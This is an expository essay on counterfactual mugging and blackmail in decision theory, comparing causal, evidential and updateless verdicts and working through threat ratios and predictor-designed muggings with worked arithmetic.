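# Exogenous and Engineered Losing Branches in Counterfactual Mugging and Blackmail

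## The two problems and how decision theories judge them

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the results of its choices are uncertain. A stranger who can forecast your behaviour tosses a coin and, after it lands tails, asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, the stranger would have given you $10,000, but only if they had forecast that you would pay the $100 after tails. In a companion problem, counterfactual blackmail, someone sets a disaster in motion because they forecast that you would pay to stop it, and then demands the money. Both problems require the agent to judge a choice partly by what happens in situations that it is not in.

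Many who think an agent should pay the mugger also think the agent should refuse the blackmailer, but it is not obvious that the same reason can support both opinions. One proposal is to distinguish the cases by the source of the bad situation. The coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent would do, so the situation in which the agent loses $100 is exogenous. The blackmailer creates the bad situation because of how they expect the agent to respond, so it is engineered. Whether this difference justifies paying in one case and refusing in the other depends on the details of the two problems.

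### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov on the discussion site LessWrong, gave the problem its standard form. The stranger is Omega, a stock character on that site and the typical example of a predictor, which is someone or something that acts on a reliable forecast of what the agent would do in a given situation. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid after tails, and gives the agent $10,000 if so and nothing if not. The forecast on heads is therefore about a request that Omega never makes.

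A branch is one way events can go, here heads or tails. Tails is the losing branch, where Omega asks the agent to give something up, and the agent must decide after the coin has landed. At that point paying looks like a loss of $100, even though Nesov calculates that, before the toss, an agent who would pay stood to gain $4,950 on average.

Nesov rules out easy answers to the problem. Omega is completely honest and the agent knows it, so the agent has no reason to suspect a rigged coin or an imaginary prize. Paying changes nothing else in the world. The agent also could not have prepared, because it learns of the game and the toss at the same moment. With advance notice, it might have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, which would have made paying the cheaper option.

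Omega will also never come back. This matters because, according to LessWrong's page on the problem, if Omega kept returning with the same offer, paying now would raise the chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. Even a reasoner who cared only about the effects of the payment would then seem to have grounds to pay.

A reader of Nesov's post proposed an everyday version that shows how much these conditions matter. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf, and it loses. Others in the discussion thought Bob should get his $100 back, but they noted that he differs from Omega in several ways: you have a long friendship with him, you would like him to do such favours again, and it is unclear that he would have kept the winnings from a friend who was not going to refund him.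 Without these differences, the case for paying has to rest on the heads branch alone.

In a postscript, Nesov weakens even that. Some people might pay because they accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some world, so a counterpart who saw heads may really be collecting $10,000. Nesov therefore supposes that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in almost all worlds, and that the agent does not care about the rest. The heads branch then exists in almost no worlds, and it had a probability of one half only in the sense that the agent could not have known better beforehand.

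The structure of counterfactual mugging does not need a figure as odd as Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a card game that it treats as equivalent to the mugging. Alice draws a card, High or Low, and may show it. In Scott Garrabrant's version, which LessWrong describes, an opponent who can predict how she plays then estimates the chance that her card is high, and that estimate determines how much she loses. Showing a low card costs her nothing, so she is tempted to show it. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, and she loses a whole dollar whenever she draws a high card. If she hides a low card, she loses money now for the sake of the case in which she drew a high one. Nobody asks Alice for money or arranges for her to draw a low card.

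### Counterfactual blackmail

In the blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), the agent is a program that has grown rich trading on the stock market. The agent is software because the blackmailer must know how the victim would respond before making the threat, and one can read how a program decides. An AI researcher, renowned for honesty and for skill at predicting how AI systems behave in simple thought experiments, gets the agent's source code. Soares and Fallenstein assume for simplicity that the researcher's predictions are then perfect.

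The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. After deployment, the virus lies dormant for a day, then activates unless the agent has wired the researcher $100 million. If the researcher deploys the virus, they send the agent proof and demand the money. But the researcher is very risk-averse and would also lose money in a crash, so they deploy the virus only once they are quite sure that the agent will pay.

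A payer is an agent that would pay on receiving such a demand, and a refuser is one that would not. Against a perfect predictor, the payer gets the message and loses $100 million, while the refuser never hears from the researcher. The refuser therefore never has to decide what to do with the virus in place, but its answer to that question still matters because the researcher consults it before deciding whether to act.

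*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) later used a variant called mechanical blackmail. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both parties and has written a program to publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, the blackmailer cannot stop it, and only a $1,000 payment from the victim within 24 hours will. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the victim will pay. The sums differ from the earlier version and there is no market, but the order of events is still forecast, threat, then demand.

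### Causal, evidential and updateless choice

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** ranks acts by what they cause, given what the agent now knows. Soares and Fallenstein describe one way to make this exact, using a diagram of the situation with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The agent cuts every arrow that leads into its own act, sets the act to "pay" or "refuse", and follows the arrows forward to see what changes, while the causes of the act stay fixed.

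In counterfactual mugging, the coin has already landed when the CDT agent chooses. Handing over $100 after tails cannot change the result, so the agent keeps its money. In the blackmail problem, the virus has already been deployed. The agent can only choose between losing $100 million and losing at least $150 million, so it pays. The researcher can predict this, which makes the CDT agent the kind of victim the researcher is looking for.

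CDT gives different advice to someone who is still choosing what kind of agent to build. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal reasoner designing a trading program would make it refuse blackmail, because that design causes the researcher to stay away. CDT can also favor committing in advance to pay in the mugging, but LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that this depends on timing. Suppose Omega makes its forecast by scanning the agent and running a simulation. A CDT agent that can commit before the scan will commit to paying, because the commitment affects what the simulation does. If it is offered the same commitment after the scan but before the toss, it declines, because it can no longer causally affect the simulation.

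**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** ranks acts by how good an outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had performed them. It differs from CDT most clearly in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing in it if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Taking both boxes cannot change what is in the closed one, so the CDT agent takes both. The EDT agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains $1,000,000.

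This difference doesn't matter in the mugging or in blackmail, because the agent has already observed what its act might otherwise have been evidence about. In the mugging, the EDT agent knows that the coin fell tails. Paying would be evidence that it is $100 poorer, but not that it will receive $10,000, so it keeps the money. It would have agreed to the deal before learning how the coin fell, on the usual assumption that it treats its own decision as evidence about Omega's simulation. In blackmail, the agent pays once it has received the message, because having paid is better news than the larger loss, as Yudkowsky and Soares show for their mechanical version.

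These verdicts assume that the agent is sure it is not a simulation. If Omega predicts by simulating the agent being asked for the money, the simulated agent may be unable to tell its situation from the real one. An agent that gives some probability to being the simulation, and cares what its original receives, has a reason to pay under both CDT and EDT. LessWrong's statement of the standard verdicts sets this possibility aside.

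**Updateless theories** have the agent follow the policy that is best in expectation before it makes any observation. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might observe. Wei Dai proposed the best-known theory of this kind, later named updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and the mugging was his first example. He wrote it as a few lines of computer code, with heads and tails swapped. When Omega demands the money, the code runs the agent's decision procedure. When Omega decides about the $10,000, the code runs Omega's prediction of that same procedure. The agent looks for the output that gives the best average over both runs, even though it knows which input it has received. The result depends on Omega's skill, because the agent would keep its $100 if it thought its output had no bearing on the prediction.

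*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, a 2023 paper that represents decision problems as causal diagrams, shows that the agent must both choose between policies instead of acts and stop conditioning on what it has observed. If it still conditioned on its observation in the mugging, it would compare the policies of paying and refusing while giving tails a probability of 1. Paying would come out $100 worse, so the agent would refuse, as a CDT agent does.

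With both changes in place, the agent pays Omega because the $10,000 still counts at its original probability. It refuses the researcher because no virus appears if its policy is to refuse. To make this seem less strange, Soares and Fallenstein describe the agent as acting as if it could not tell whether it is really looking at the virus or exists only in the blackmailer's prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a closely related theory, functional decision theory. Its agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and assumes that an accurate predictor's forecast would change along with that output. They prefer a version in which the agent chooses among policies, and this agent refuses mechanical blackmail even after receiving the letter.

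| Theory | Mugging, after tails | Blackmail, after the virus is in place |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Keeps the $100 | Pays the $100 million |
| EDT | Keeps the $100 | Pays the $100 million |
| Updateless theories | Pay the $100 | Refuse |

There is less disagreement about the mugging than the table suggests, because LessWrong reports general agreement that anyone able to commit in advance should do so. The remaining dispute, over what to do without a prior commitment, is deeper than the table suggests because it concerns what makes a choice rational. In his critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the idea that a choice is rational because people who make it end up richer. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds no consensus on Newcomb's problem after fifty-seven years of debate, and sides with CDT on the versions that someone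 could build.

Even if the updateless verdicts are right, they look odd side by side. An updateless agent pays Omega $100 although it gains nothing by paying, and only a possible self who saw heads benefits. Faced with the virus, the same agent refuses a payment that would immediately save it at least $50 million. In both cases a predictor has forecast the agent's response to a demand and acted on the forecast, and the agent sets aside what it can see in favour of a branch it is not in. If counterfactual gains are a reason to pay the mugger, why is a demand that comes with a threat any different?

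## How a policy changes what a branch pays and how likely it is

A threat differs from Omega's request because how the agent would respond helps determine whether it is threatened. Being willing to pay Omega changes only how much the agent gains or loses, while being willing to pay the researcher also leads the researcher to deploy the virus. An updateless agent considers both effects when it compares policies, so it can consistently pay Omega and refuse the researcher.

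### The payoff effect and the probability effect

The value of a policy is an average over branches. For each branch, one multiplies its probability under the policy by the agent's payoff there under the policy, and then adds up the results:

V(policy) = Σ P(branch | policy) × U(branch, policy)

P stands for probability, U for the payoff (here in dollars), and Σ for the sum over all branches. The policy appears twice on the right because it can change what the agent gets in a branch and also how likely the branch is. The difference between paying and refusing, V(pay) − V(refuse), therefore splits into two sums:

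Payoff effect = Σ P(branch | pay) × [U(branch, pay) − U(branch, refuse)]

Probability effect = Σ [P(branch | pay) − P(branch | refuse)] × U(branch, refuse)

The payoff effect is calculated by changing only the payoffs, with every branch as likely as it is for a payer. The probability effect then changes only the probabilities, using the payoffs a refuser would get. The two effects add up to the full difference because the terms that combine a payer's probabilities with a refuser's payoffs cancel. This is ordinary algebra, not a result from the literature on these problems. Accountants use the same method to separate the effects of price and quantity sold on a change in revenue.

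If the coin is fair and Omega is honest, a payer in *Counterfactual Mugging* gets $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, while a refuser gets nothing either way. The payoff effect of paying is therefore 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100, or +$4,950. The probability effect is zero because heads and tails each have a probability of one half under both policies.

In one branch of the virus case, the researcher deploys the virus, and in the other they leave the agent alone. With a perfect predictor, a payer is certain to be in the first branch and a refuser in the second. Once the virus is in place, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so the payoff effect is +$50 million. But paying also raises the probability of the virus from 0 to 1. A refuser would lose $150 million in the virus branch and nothing in the other, so the probability effect is −$150 million. Overall, paying is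 worse by $100 million.

| | Payoff effect | Probability effect | Paying minus refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging | +$4,950 | 0 | +$4,950 |
| Virus | +$50 million | −$150 million | −$100 million |

A CDT agent assigns probability 1 to the branch it observes. Once it has received the researcher's demand, it therefore considers only the $50 million and ignores how its policy affects the probability of the demand. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails ignores the prize on heads for the same reason.

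The card game from *Embedded Agency* has the same structure as the mugging. The deal fixes how often Alice draws a low card, and her policy of hiding or showing low cards changes only how much she loses with each card.

### Engineered branches that the agent wants

The probability effect can also work in the agent's favour. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their agent refuses mechanical blackmail for the same reason it takes one box in a transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In this version, the agent sees whether its box contains $1,000,000 before deciding whether to take an additional $1,000. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and fills the box if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw the box full.

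An agent with this policy sees a full box 99% of the time, and one that would take both sees a full box 1% of the time. If the box is empty, either agent takes the $1,000. Switching from taking the $1,000 to leaving it when the box is full has a payoff effect of −$990, because the agent gives up $1,000 in a branch it reaches 99% of the time, and a probability effect of +$980,000. The full box is an engineered branch, since the predictor fills the box because of how it expects the agent to respond, but the agent wants to be in this branch. It gives up $1,000 to make its situation more likely, whereas a blackmail victim accepts a loss to make its situation less likely.

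In ordinary trade, too, a shop sends more offers to people who tend to buy, and a customer who likes the offers has no reason to discourage them. So an engineered branch is not by itself a reason for the agent to refuse. Whether the agent should refuse depends on which policy makes the branch more likely and whether the agent would like to be in it.

### Choices about how to divide the branches

The size of each effect depends on the choice of weights. One could instead weight the change in payoffs by a refuser's probabilities, and the change in probabilities by a payer's payoffs. In the virus case, the payoff effect would then be zero, because a refuser never faces the virus, and the probability effect would be −$100 million, so the total would be the same. An advantage of using a payer's probabilities for the payoff effect is that, against a perfect predictor, it equals the $50 million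 that an agent facing the demand would save by paying. The choice makes no difference in the mugging, because the policy doesn't change the probabilities of heads and tails.

How one divides events into branches matters more. If we count "heads with the prize" and "heads without the prize" as separate branches of the mugging, being a payer raises the probability of heads with the prize from 0 to one half. The probability effect, which was zero, becomes +$5,000. The payoff effect shrinks to −$50, because the agent hands over $100 on tails, which has probability one half. The total is still $4,950.

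So to distinguish the mugging from blackmail, one must check whether the agent's policy changes the probability of the losing branch, not just whether it changes some probability in the calculation. Omega asks for $100 with probability one half under either policy, however finely one divides the heads side, while the researcher's virus is impossible if the agent is a refuser and certain if the agent is a payer.

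It also matters whether the agent's policy affects the harm or only whether the demand arrives. In Soares and Fallenstein's evidential blackmail problem, it affects only whether the demand arrives. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts how the program would respond to a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The researcher explains all this in the message without revealing which of the two is true.

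A payer gets the message 99.6% of the time and pays $100 million each time. In the remaining 0.4% of cases it loses $150 million to the scandal, so its average loss is $100.2 million. A refuser gets the message only when there is a scandal, and loses $0.6 million on average. If we sort the branches by whether the message arrives, paying has a payoff effect of +$49.2 million and a probability effect of −$148.8 million, which looks much like the virus case. If we sort them by whether there is a scandal, the payoff effect is −$99.6 million and the probability effect is zero.

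Refusing is better by $99.6 million on either division, but the second shows why more clearly. The scandal is equally likely under every policy, and no payment can prevent it. The researcher has engineered only a situation in which, given the message, paying would mean that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying has no effect on the scandal. In the virus case, however, the researcher creates the harm, and paying stops it.

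### Nesov's contrast between utility and probability

Nesov drew a very similar distinction in words, in a LessWrong discussion about what "blackmail" means. In his account, the agent in both problems sacrifices something in the actual world for the sake of a counterfactual one. An agent who pays the mugger does so to raise the utility of the world in which the coin landed heads, while an agent who refuses the blackmailer does so to raise the probability of the world in which no threat arrives.

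In the virus case, an agent that refuses would lose an extra $50 million if the virus were in place, but a policy of refusing raises the probability that the researcher leaves the agent alone from 0 to 1. Nesov also tentatively offered a simpler definition, that someone is blackmailing you when you wish the situation were not happening and the right response is the one that makes it as improbable as possible.

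Elsewhere in the discussion he compared these situations to the mugging with another player in place of the fair coin. A coin lands the same way whatever the agent would do afterwards, but a player may act on a forecast of what the agent would do. The essay *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* develops a related idea. It argues that a predictor who acts on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise is "really just another player", whose actions one can always describe as an attempt to get some outcome they prefer.

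The essay compares blackmail to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. A responder who turns down $1 out of $10 loses $1 on that occasion. But proposers who expect lopsided offers to fail make fairer ones, so a policy of rejecting $1 makes it less likely that anyone will offer so little. Refusing leaves the responder worse off in the branch with the bad offer but makes that branch less likely, as it does in blackmail.

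The presence of another player doesn't distinguish the two problems, however, because Omega also acts on a forecast. *Pragmatic FDT* rightly counts the mugging among the problems with this type of predictor. Omega's forecast determines the prize on heads, and the coin alone determines whether Omega asks for money, whereas the blackmailer's forecast determines whether there is a demand at all. Nesov's remark about replacing the coin applies to a forecast that determines whether there is a demand.

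Stuart Armstrong objected that Nesov's definition was too broad because it also fits the blackmailer. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to set off nuclear bombs that would destroy both sides. If the victim refuses, carrying out the threat is against the blackmailer's own interest, but a commitment to carry it out makes refusal less likely. The blackmailer therefore accepts a loss in one situation to make that situation less probable, just as the victim does. Armstrong thought the definition would also fit many ordinary negotiations.

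A variant of the virus case shows this. Suppose the researcher could still disarm the virus for free after a refusal, and the agent pays only if it expects the researcher to let the virus run. Letting it run would cost the researcher $150 million. But a policy of letting it run raises the probability of payment from 0 to 1, so the researcher never bears that loss, and the policy's $100 million gain comes entirely from the change in probability.

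Nesov replied that Armstrong had left some of the blackmailer's options out of the game. A blackmailer can decide not to threaten anyone, whether or not the victim would have given in, and so controls what happens outside the situation in which the victim has refused, including how good those outcomes are. On Nesov's definition, the victim can change only how probable the other outcomes are. Armstrong asked for a worked example showing the difference, but Nesov answered only that simple blackmail was one, and the exchange ended there.

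The reply works if the blackmailer's choice includes whether to make the threat. It is less convincing once the blackmailer has made the threat and been refused. The blackmailer's position then resembles the victim's, because each can only stick to a response that leaves them worse off and hope that being known for it keeps the situation rare. An agent can therefore use a probability effect to see that refusing is the better policy even when an observer can't use it to tell who is blackmailing whom.

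This is less of a problem for the agent than for someone who wants a definition. The agent has to compare paying with refusing, and it can do that without deciding what "blackmail" means. It also doesn't need to know the default state of affairs, which Nesov found hard to pin down once a threat has arrived. Adding the same amount to the payoff in every branch, under both policies, changes neither effect, so the agent can measure gains and losses from any starting point.

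### The threat ratio

So far the blackmailer's forecasts have been perfect. If they can be wrong, a refuser sometimes receives a threat anyway and suffers the full harm, so refusing may no longer be the better policy.

Let c be the sum demanded and L the harm that follows a refusal. Let q be the probability that a payer receives a threat. The threat ratio, r, is the probability that a refuser receives a threat divided by q. A payer loses c whenever a threat arrives, so its average loss is q × c. A refuser receives threats with probability r × q and loses L each time, so its average loss is r × q × L. Refusing is better when r × q × L is smaller than q × c, and since q appears on both sides, it cancels:

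Refuse if r < c/L

An agent that attracts many threats should therefore use the same threshold as one that attracts few, as long as the ratio is the same. The number of threats affects how much the choice of policy matters, but not which policy is better.

At r = 0, refusers never receive threats, so the threat is fully engineered around the expectation of payment, and refusing is better no matter how small the demand is. At r = 1, payers and refusers receive threats equally often. The threat is then like a storm, which is just as likely to reach a homeowner who would buy shutters as one who would not, so buying them makes sense whenever the damage would cost more than the shutters. An updateless agent and a CDT agent agree about such cases.

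For the virus, c/L is 100/150, or two thirds. The following table shows the results, in millions of dollars, for different threat ratios if a payer is certain to receive the demand.

| Threat ratio | Refuser's average loss | Payoff effect | Probability effect | Paying minus refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +50 | −150 | −100 |
| 0.5 | 75 | +50 | −75 | −25 |
| 2/3 | 100 | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 120 | +50 | −30 | +20 |
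| 1 | 150 | +50 | 0 | +50 |

The payoff effect is the same in every row, because a payer always saves $50 million once the virus is in place. The rows differ in how much of the danger the agent could have avoided by being a refuser. At a threat ratio of 0.5, a refuser still escapes half the threats, which is worth more than the $50 million. At 0.8, it escapes too few threats to make up for losing that saving.

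The threshold of two thirds is an upper limit, since the crash would cost the agent at least $150 million. If the crash cost $1 billion, the threshold would fall to one tenth. A blackmailer who forecasts badly can therefore still make payment the better policy by threatening more harm or asking for less money. For a given threat ratio, the largest demand worth paying is r × L. An updateless agent facing a ratio of 0.1 and a loss of $150 million would refuse to pay $100 million but would pay $10 million.

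The ratio can exceed 1. A gang might single out people it expects to refuse, to make examples of them. Paying then reduces the chance of a threat as well as the damage from it, and can be the better policy even when the demand is larger than the harm. If refusers receive twice as many threats as payers, an agent loses less overall by paying $200 per threat than by refusing and losing $150 per threat. The gang engineers its threats as deliberately as the researcher does, but the agent has a reason to pay because the gang targets refusers.

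### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail problem, an imperfect blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in harm. A payer always receives the letter and loses $1,000. A refuser receives it only when the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment, which happens with probability 0.0009, so a refuser loses $900 on average. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing, though only by $100.

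The paper states no general threshold, but the rule above gives 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%, for its numbers. The next example does not fit this threshold. It gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent should pay, but a refuser would then lose only $110 on average, so refusing would be much better. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.11%, which would make the average loss $1,100.

The two effects in this example are large but nearly cancel. At an error rate of 0.09%, the payoff effect of paying is +$999,000 and the probability effect is −$999,100. Raising the error rate by little more than a hundredth of a percentage point would reverse the recommendation. An agent would need to know a great deal about the blackmailer to be confident which recommendation applied.

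The blackmailer's mistakes about payers also matter. Suppose the blackmailer still threatens 0.09% of refusers but, out of caution, threatens only half of all payers. A payer now loses $500 on average and a refuser still loses $900, so paying is better. The blackmailer is no more likely to threaten a refuser than before, but is half as likely to threaten a payer, which doubles the threat ratio to 0.18%.

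If the blackmailer recognises payers and refusers with equal accuracy, refusing is the better policy when that accuracy is higher than L/(L + c). For the virus, this threshold is 150/250, so the researcher only has to be right more than 60% of the time. For mechanical blackmail, the threshold is about 99.9%.

Soares and Fallenstein stress that an agent's policy can matter in this way even when the predictor is imperfect, and give the example of programmers who can predict their own system with 90% accuracy. Against a blackmailer with that accuracy, refusing would be the better policy in the virus case but not in mechanical blackmail, where a payer would lose $900 on average and a refuser $100,000. So the updateless approach recommends paying small demands that come with very large threats when the blackmailer is a merely good forecaster, and does not support a general rule of never giving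 in to threats.

Omega's mistakes change who gets the prize on heads, but not how often it asks for the $100. If Omega is right 90% of the time, a payer gets the $10,000 in 90% of heads cases and a refuser gets it by mistake in 10%. The expected advantage of being a payer falls from $4,950 to $3,950. Paying remains the better policy as long as Omega's accuracy is above 50.5%, because the prize is so much larger than the payment.

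Evidence about the threat ratio is easy to misread. Heighn's *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* discusses a critic's example in which a blackmailer picks one person each year, with only a 1 in a googol (10^100) chance of picking someone who would not give in. This means refusers are almost perfectly safe if there are similar numbers of payers and refusers, but not necessarily otherwise.

But this figure is the share of victims who are refusers, and the agent needs to know the share of refusers who become victims. Suppose that 10% of victims and 10% of the population are refusers. Refusers and payers then face the same risk, so the threat ratio is 1 and refusing gives no protection. Nine out of ten victims are payers, but only because nine out of ten people are, so this isn't evidence that the blackmailer is choosing people who will pay. The threat ratio is the odds that a victim is a refuser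 divided by the odds that a member of the population is one.

When the ratio is extremely low, refusing can be the better policy even if the harm is enormous. *Pragmatic FDT* discusses Bomb, a thought experiment in which an agent can pay $100 for a safe option or take a free one that, according to a note, contains a bomb. The essay recasts this as a ransomware attack. An extortionist encrypts a company's data and leaves a note demanding $100 only after predicting that the company will pay, and this prediction is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. If a company that would pay always receives the note, then by the threshold, refusing is the better policy unless losing the data would cost more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

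The company that does receive the note by mistake still loses its data. Likewise, if the letter arrives in mechanical blackmail, the agent that refuses to pay $1,000 loses $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it should refuse even when it holds the letter and knows that the blackmailer was wrong. They argue that it is advantageous to be the kind of agent that makes such choices. The arithmetic supports that claim about policies, but it cannot refute Schwarz's objection that doing better on average does not make a choice rational.

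*Pragmatic FDT* also has to explain why the extortionist would leave refusers alone. Its only addition to the Bomb problem is that a refusal harms the extortionist through a wasted attack, police attention and bad publicity. Without that harm, an extortionist would lose nothing by attacking companies that were never going to pay. If they attacked everyone, the ratio would be 1, and a company would do better to pay the $100 whenever its data was worth more.

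## Counterfactual muggings designed to take the agent's money

An extortionist chooses terms that make money, but Omega seems not to. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega loses an average of $4,950 on each agent who would pay, which some readers of Nesov's post found suspicious. One asked why a being that wanted more money, and could predict something as complicated as a person, would ever toss a coin that might land heads. Another thought Omega didn't mind giving money away, since it also gives away a million dollars in Newcomb's problem.

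A predictor that wanted money would change the terms. It could load the coin, promise a prize it never pays, or approach people only after they have lost the toss. In most such schemes, the losing branch is still exogenous, as in the original problem, because the agent's policy has no effect on its probability. But the agent shouldn't always pay. When the probability effect is zero, whether to pay depends only on the payoff effect, which the predictor can make negative.

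### Biased coins

Let q be the probability of tails. A payer loses $100 with probability q and gains $10,000 with probability 1 − q, while a refuser gets nothing either way:

V(pay) − V(refuse) = (1 − q) × 10,000 − q × 100

This is positive when q is below 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. The prize is a hundred times the demand, so paying is a mistake only if tails is more than a hundred times as likely as heads. The table uses Nesov's sums with invented probabilities.

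| Probability of tails | Payer's average gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +$4,950 |
| 0.9 | +$910 |
| 0.99 | +$1 |
| 0.995 | −$49.50 |
| 0.999 | −$89.90 |

Some versions in the literature use a biased coin. In *SUDT*, a post that sets out a toy version of updateless decision theory, Omega tosses a coin with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on one side. With Nesov's payoffs, a payer loses $89.90 on average if heads is the rare side and gains $9,989.90 on average if tails is. In the second case, an agent that Omega asks for $100 has had very bad luck. The two situations look the same at the moment of the request, because in both the coin has landed tails and Omega wants $100.

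A predictor can also leave the coin fair and change the amounts. For a prize R and a demand c, paying is right while the probability q of the demand is below R/(R + c). One commenter on Nesov's post swapped the two amounts, so that Omega says it would have given you $100, but you would have refused to hand over $10,000. With a fair coin, being a payer then loses $4,950 on average. The reply was that whether to be a payer depends on how often Omega makes the demand. If it demanded $10,000 one time in a billion and otherwise gave payers $100, being a payer would be well worth it.

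The swapped version weakens a popular argument in the same discussion. The argument is that you should be a payer because you would wish you were one if Omega told you that you had just missed $10,000 because you would have refused to pay $100. A refuser who sees heads has this regret in every version of the problem, including those in which payers lose heavily. The regret shows only that paying is better on heads. To know whether paying is the better policy, the agent has to work out the average payoff across heads and tails.

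Another commenter's Omega exploits a weakness in the agent. It tells you that quirks in your neurology would have made you bet your $100 against its $46.32 if it had offered, and that you lost. If the coin was fair, this bet costs a payer $26.84 on average. The commenter who replied would not pay. He compared asking what his quirks would have made him do to asking a calculator for 2 + 2 when only the right answer matters. An updateless agent would also refuse. It pays Nesov's Omega because that bet was a good one, whether or not the agent would have accepted it.

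### Why the predictor's profit is the payer's loss

A predictor could invent schemes with more outcomes than heads and tails, but it can't escape a simple constraint. Let t(b) be the amount that a payer hands over in branch b, counted as negative if the payer receives money. If the predictor and the payer agree on the probabilities, and money moves only between the two of them, then:

Predictor's expected profit = Σ P(b) × t(b)

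Payer's expected gain = −Σ P(b) × t(b)

An agent that refuses exchanges no money with the predictor, so paying is worse than refusing by exactly the amount the predictor expects to make. If both sides value only money, an updateless agent should and will decline any mugging that profits the predictor, and it will pay only predictors that lose money to it on average.

The argument only works if refusers get zero, so it doesn't cover a predictor that would harm them on heads. There are also three ways for the predictor to profit, or at least be satisfied, while the agent is still better off paying.

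The simplest case is a difference in beliefs. If the agent thinks the coin is fair and the predictor thinks it lands tails 99.9% of the time, the agent expects to gain $4,950 by paying and the predictor expects to make $89.90. Both can be reasonable given what they know, but at least one of them has the wrong odds. If the agent knows that the predictor is better informed and wants money, it should doubt its own odds. An updateless agent can't do this by revising its beliefs when it hears the offer, so it has to have considered beforehand which coins a money-seeking predictor would be likely to use.

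Money may also be worth more to the agent in some branches than in others, which is why people buy insurance. Suppose a homeowner has $11,000 and a 0.5% chance each year of a fire that would cost $10,000. An insurer covers the loss of anyone it predicts would pay $100 at the end of a year without a fire. This is a counterfactual mugging in which tails has a 99.5% probability, and the insurer makes $49.50 on average from each payer. But if the homeowner values every doubling of wealth equally, paying is still the better policy, because a refuser risks being left with $1,000.

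The same attitude to money can make an agent refuse terms that cost the predictor money. A comment on *In defense of open minded UDT*, a post about updateless agents that can revise their starting beliefs, points out that an agent willing to give up $100 in one branch for $10,000 in another need not be willing to make that trade arbitrarily many times. Suppose Omega tosses one fair coin. On tails it repeatedly asks for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000 for each request the agent would have agreed to. An agent that has $20,000, and values every doubling equally, does best to agree to 99 requests. Agreeing to 198 would leave it with $200 on tails, which is no better than refusing them all. Omega expects to lose $4,950 on each request the agent agrees to, and would expect to lose the same amount on each further request that the agent does best to refuse.

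Finally, the predictor may want something other than money. Commenters suggested that Omega is bored or enjoys watching what people choose, and one proposed treating it as a mindless robot that burns the $100 and then destroys itself. Such an Omega could run a scheme that loses money, but the payer's calculation stays the same.

### Requests with no prize behind them

A predictor that never pays the prize can take the agent's money without a loaded coin. Let h be the probability that an agent who pays would have received the $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. With a fair coin, that agent's average gain in dollars is 0.5 × h × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100, which is positive when h is above 1%. One of Nesov's readers also concluded that paying makes sense only if the probability that Omega is both accurate and trustworthy is at least 1%.

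A predictor could toss a fair coin, walk away if it lands heads, and approach the agent with Omega's speech if it lands tails. The coin was fair and did land tails, but the predictor would have paid nothing on heads. Here h is zero, and an agent that pays loses $50 per toss on average. In the lottery version, Bob would buy a ticket for himself and, after it lost, tell you he had bought it for you.

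In the original problem, Omega's honesty rules out a mugging designed to take the agent's money, but it isn't obvious how much that honesty has to cover. A comment on Nesov's post argues that Omega may know in advance how the coin will land. Omega could even say that it will toss the coin in a thousand years and has already foreseen tails. The calculation needs only even odds from the agent's point of view. A reply adds that Omega must have decided to make the bet without relying on what it knew about the coin.

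This condition also bears on *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, which asks where the 0.5s in the calculation come from. Its first answer is that each outcome had a probability of one half until Omega reported the toss. That is true of the coin, but the agent needs to know whether heads would have brought a prize. If the predictor tells the agent about the toss only after tails, the coin still lands tails half the time, but every toss the agent hears about has landed tails, and heads brings no prize.

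In practice, an agent might not know whether it is dealing with Omega or with a con man who tells everyone that a coin landed tails without tossing one. An honest predictor asks for money only half the time, so con men's share of the requests is larger than their share of the predictors. If 1.5% of predictors are honest, an agent that pays loses about $24 on average for each predictor it meets. Paying becomes worthwhile when about 2% of predictors are honest, which means that honest predictors make 1% of the requests.

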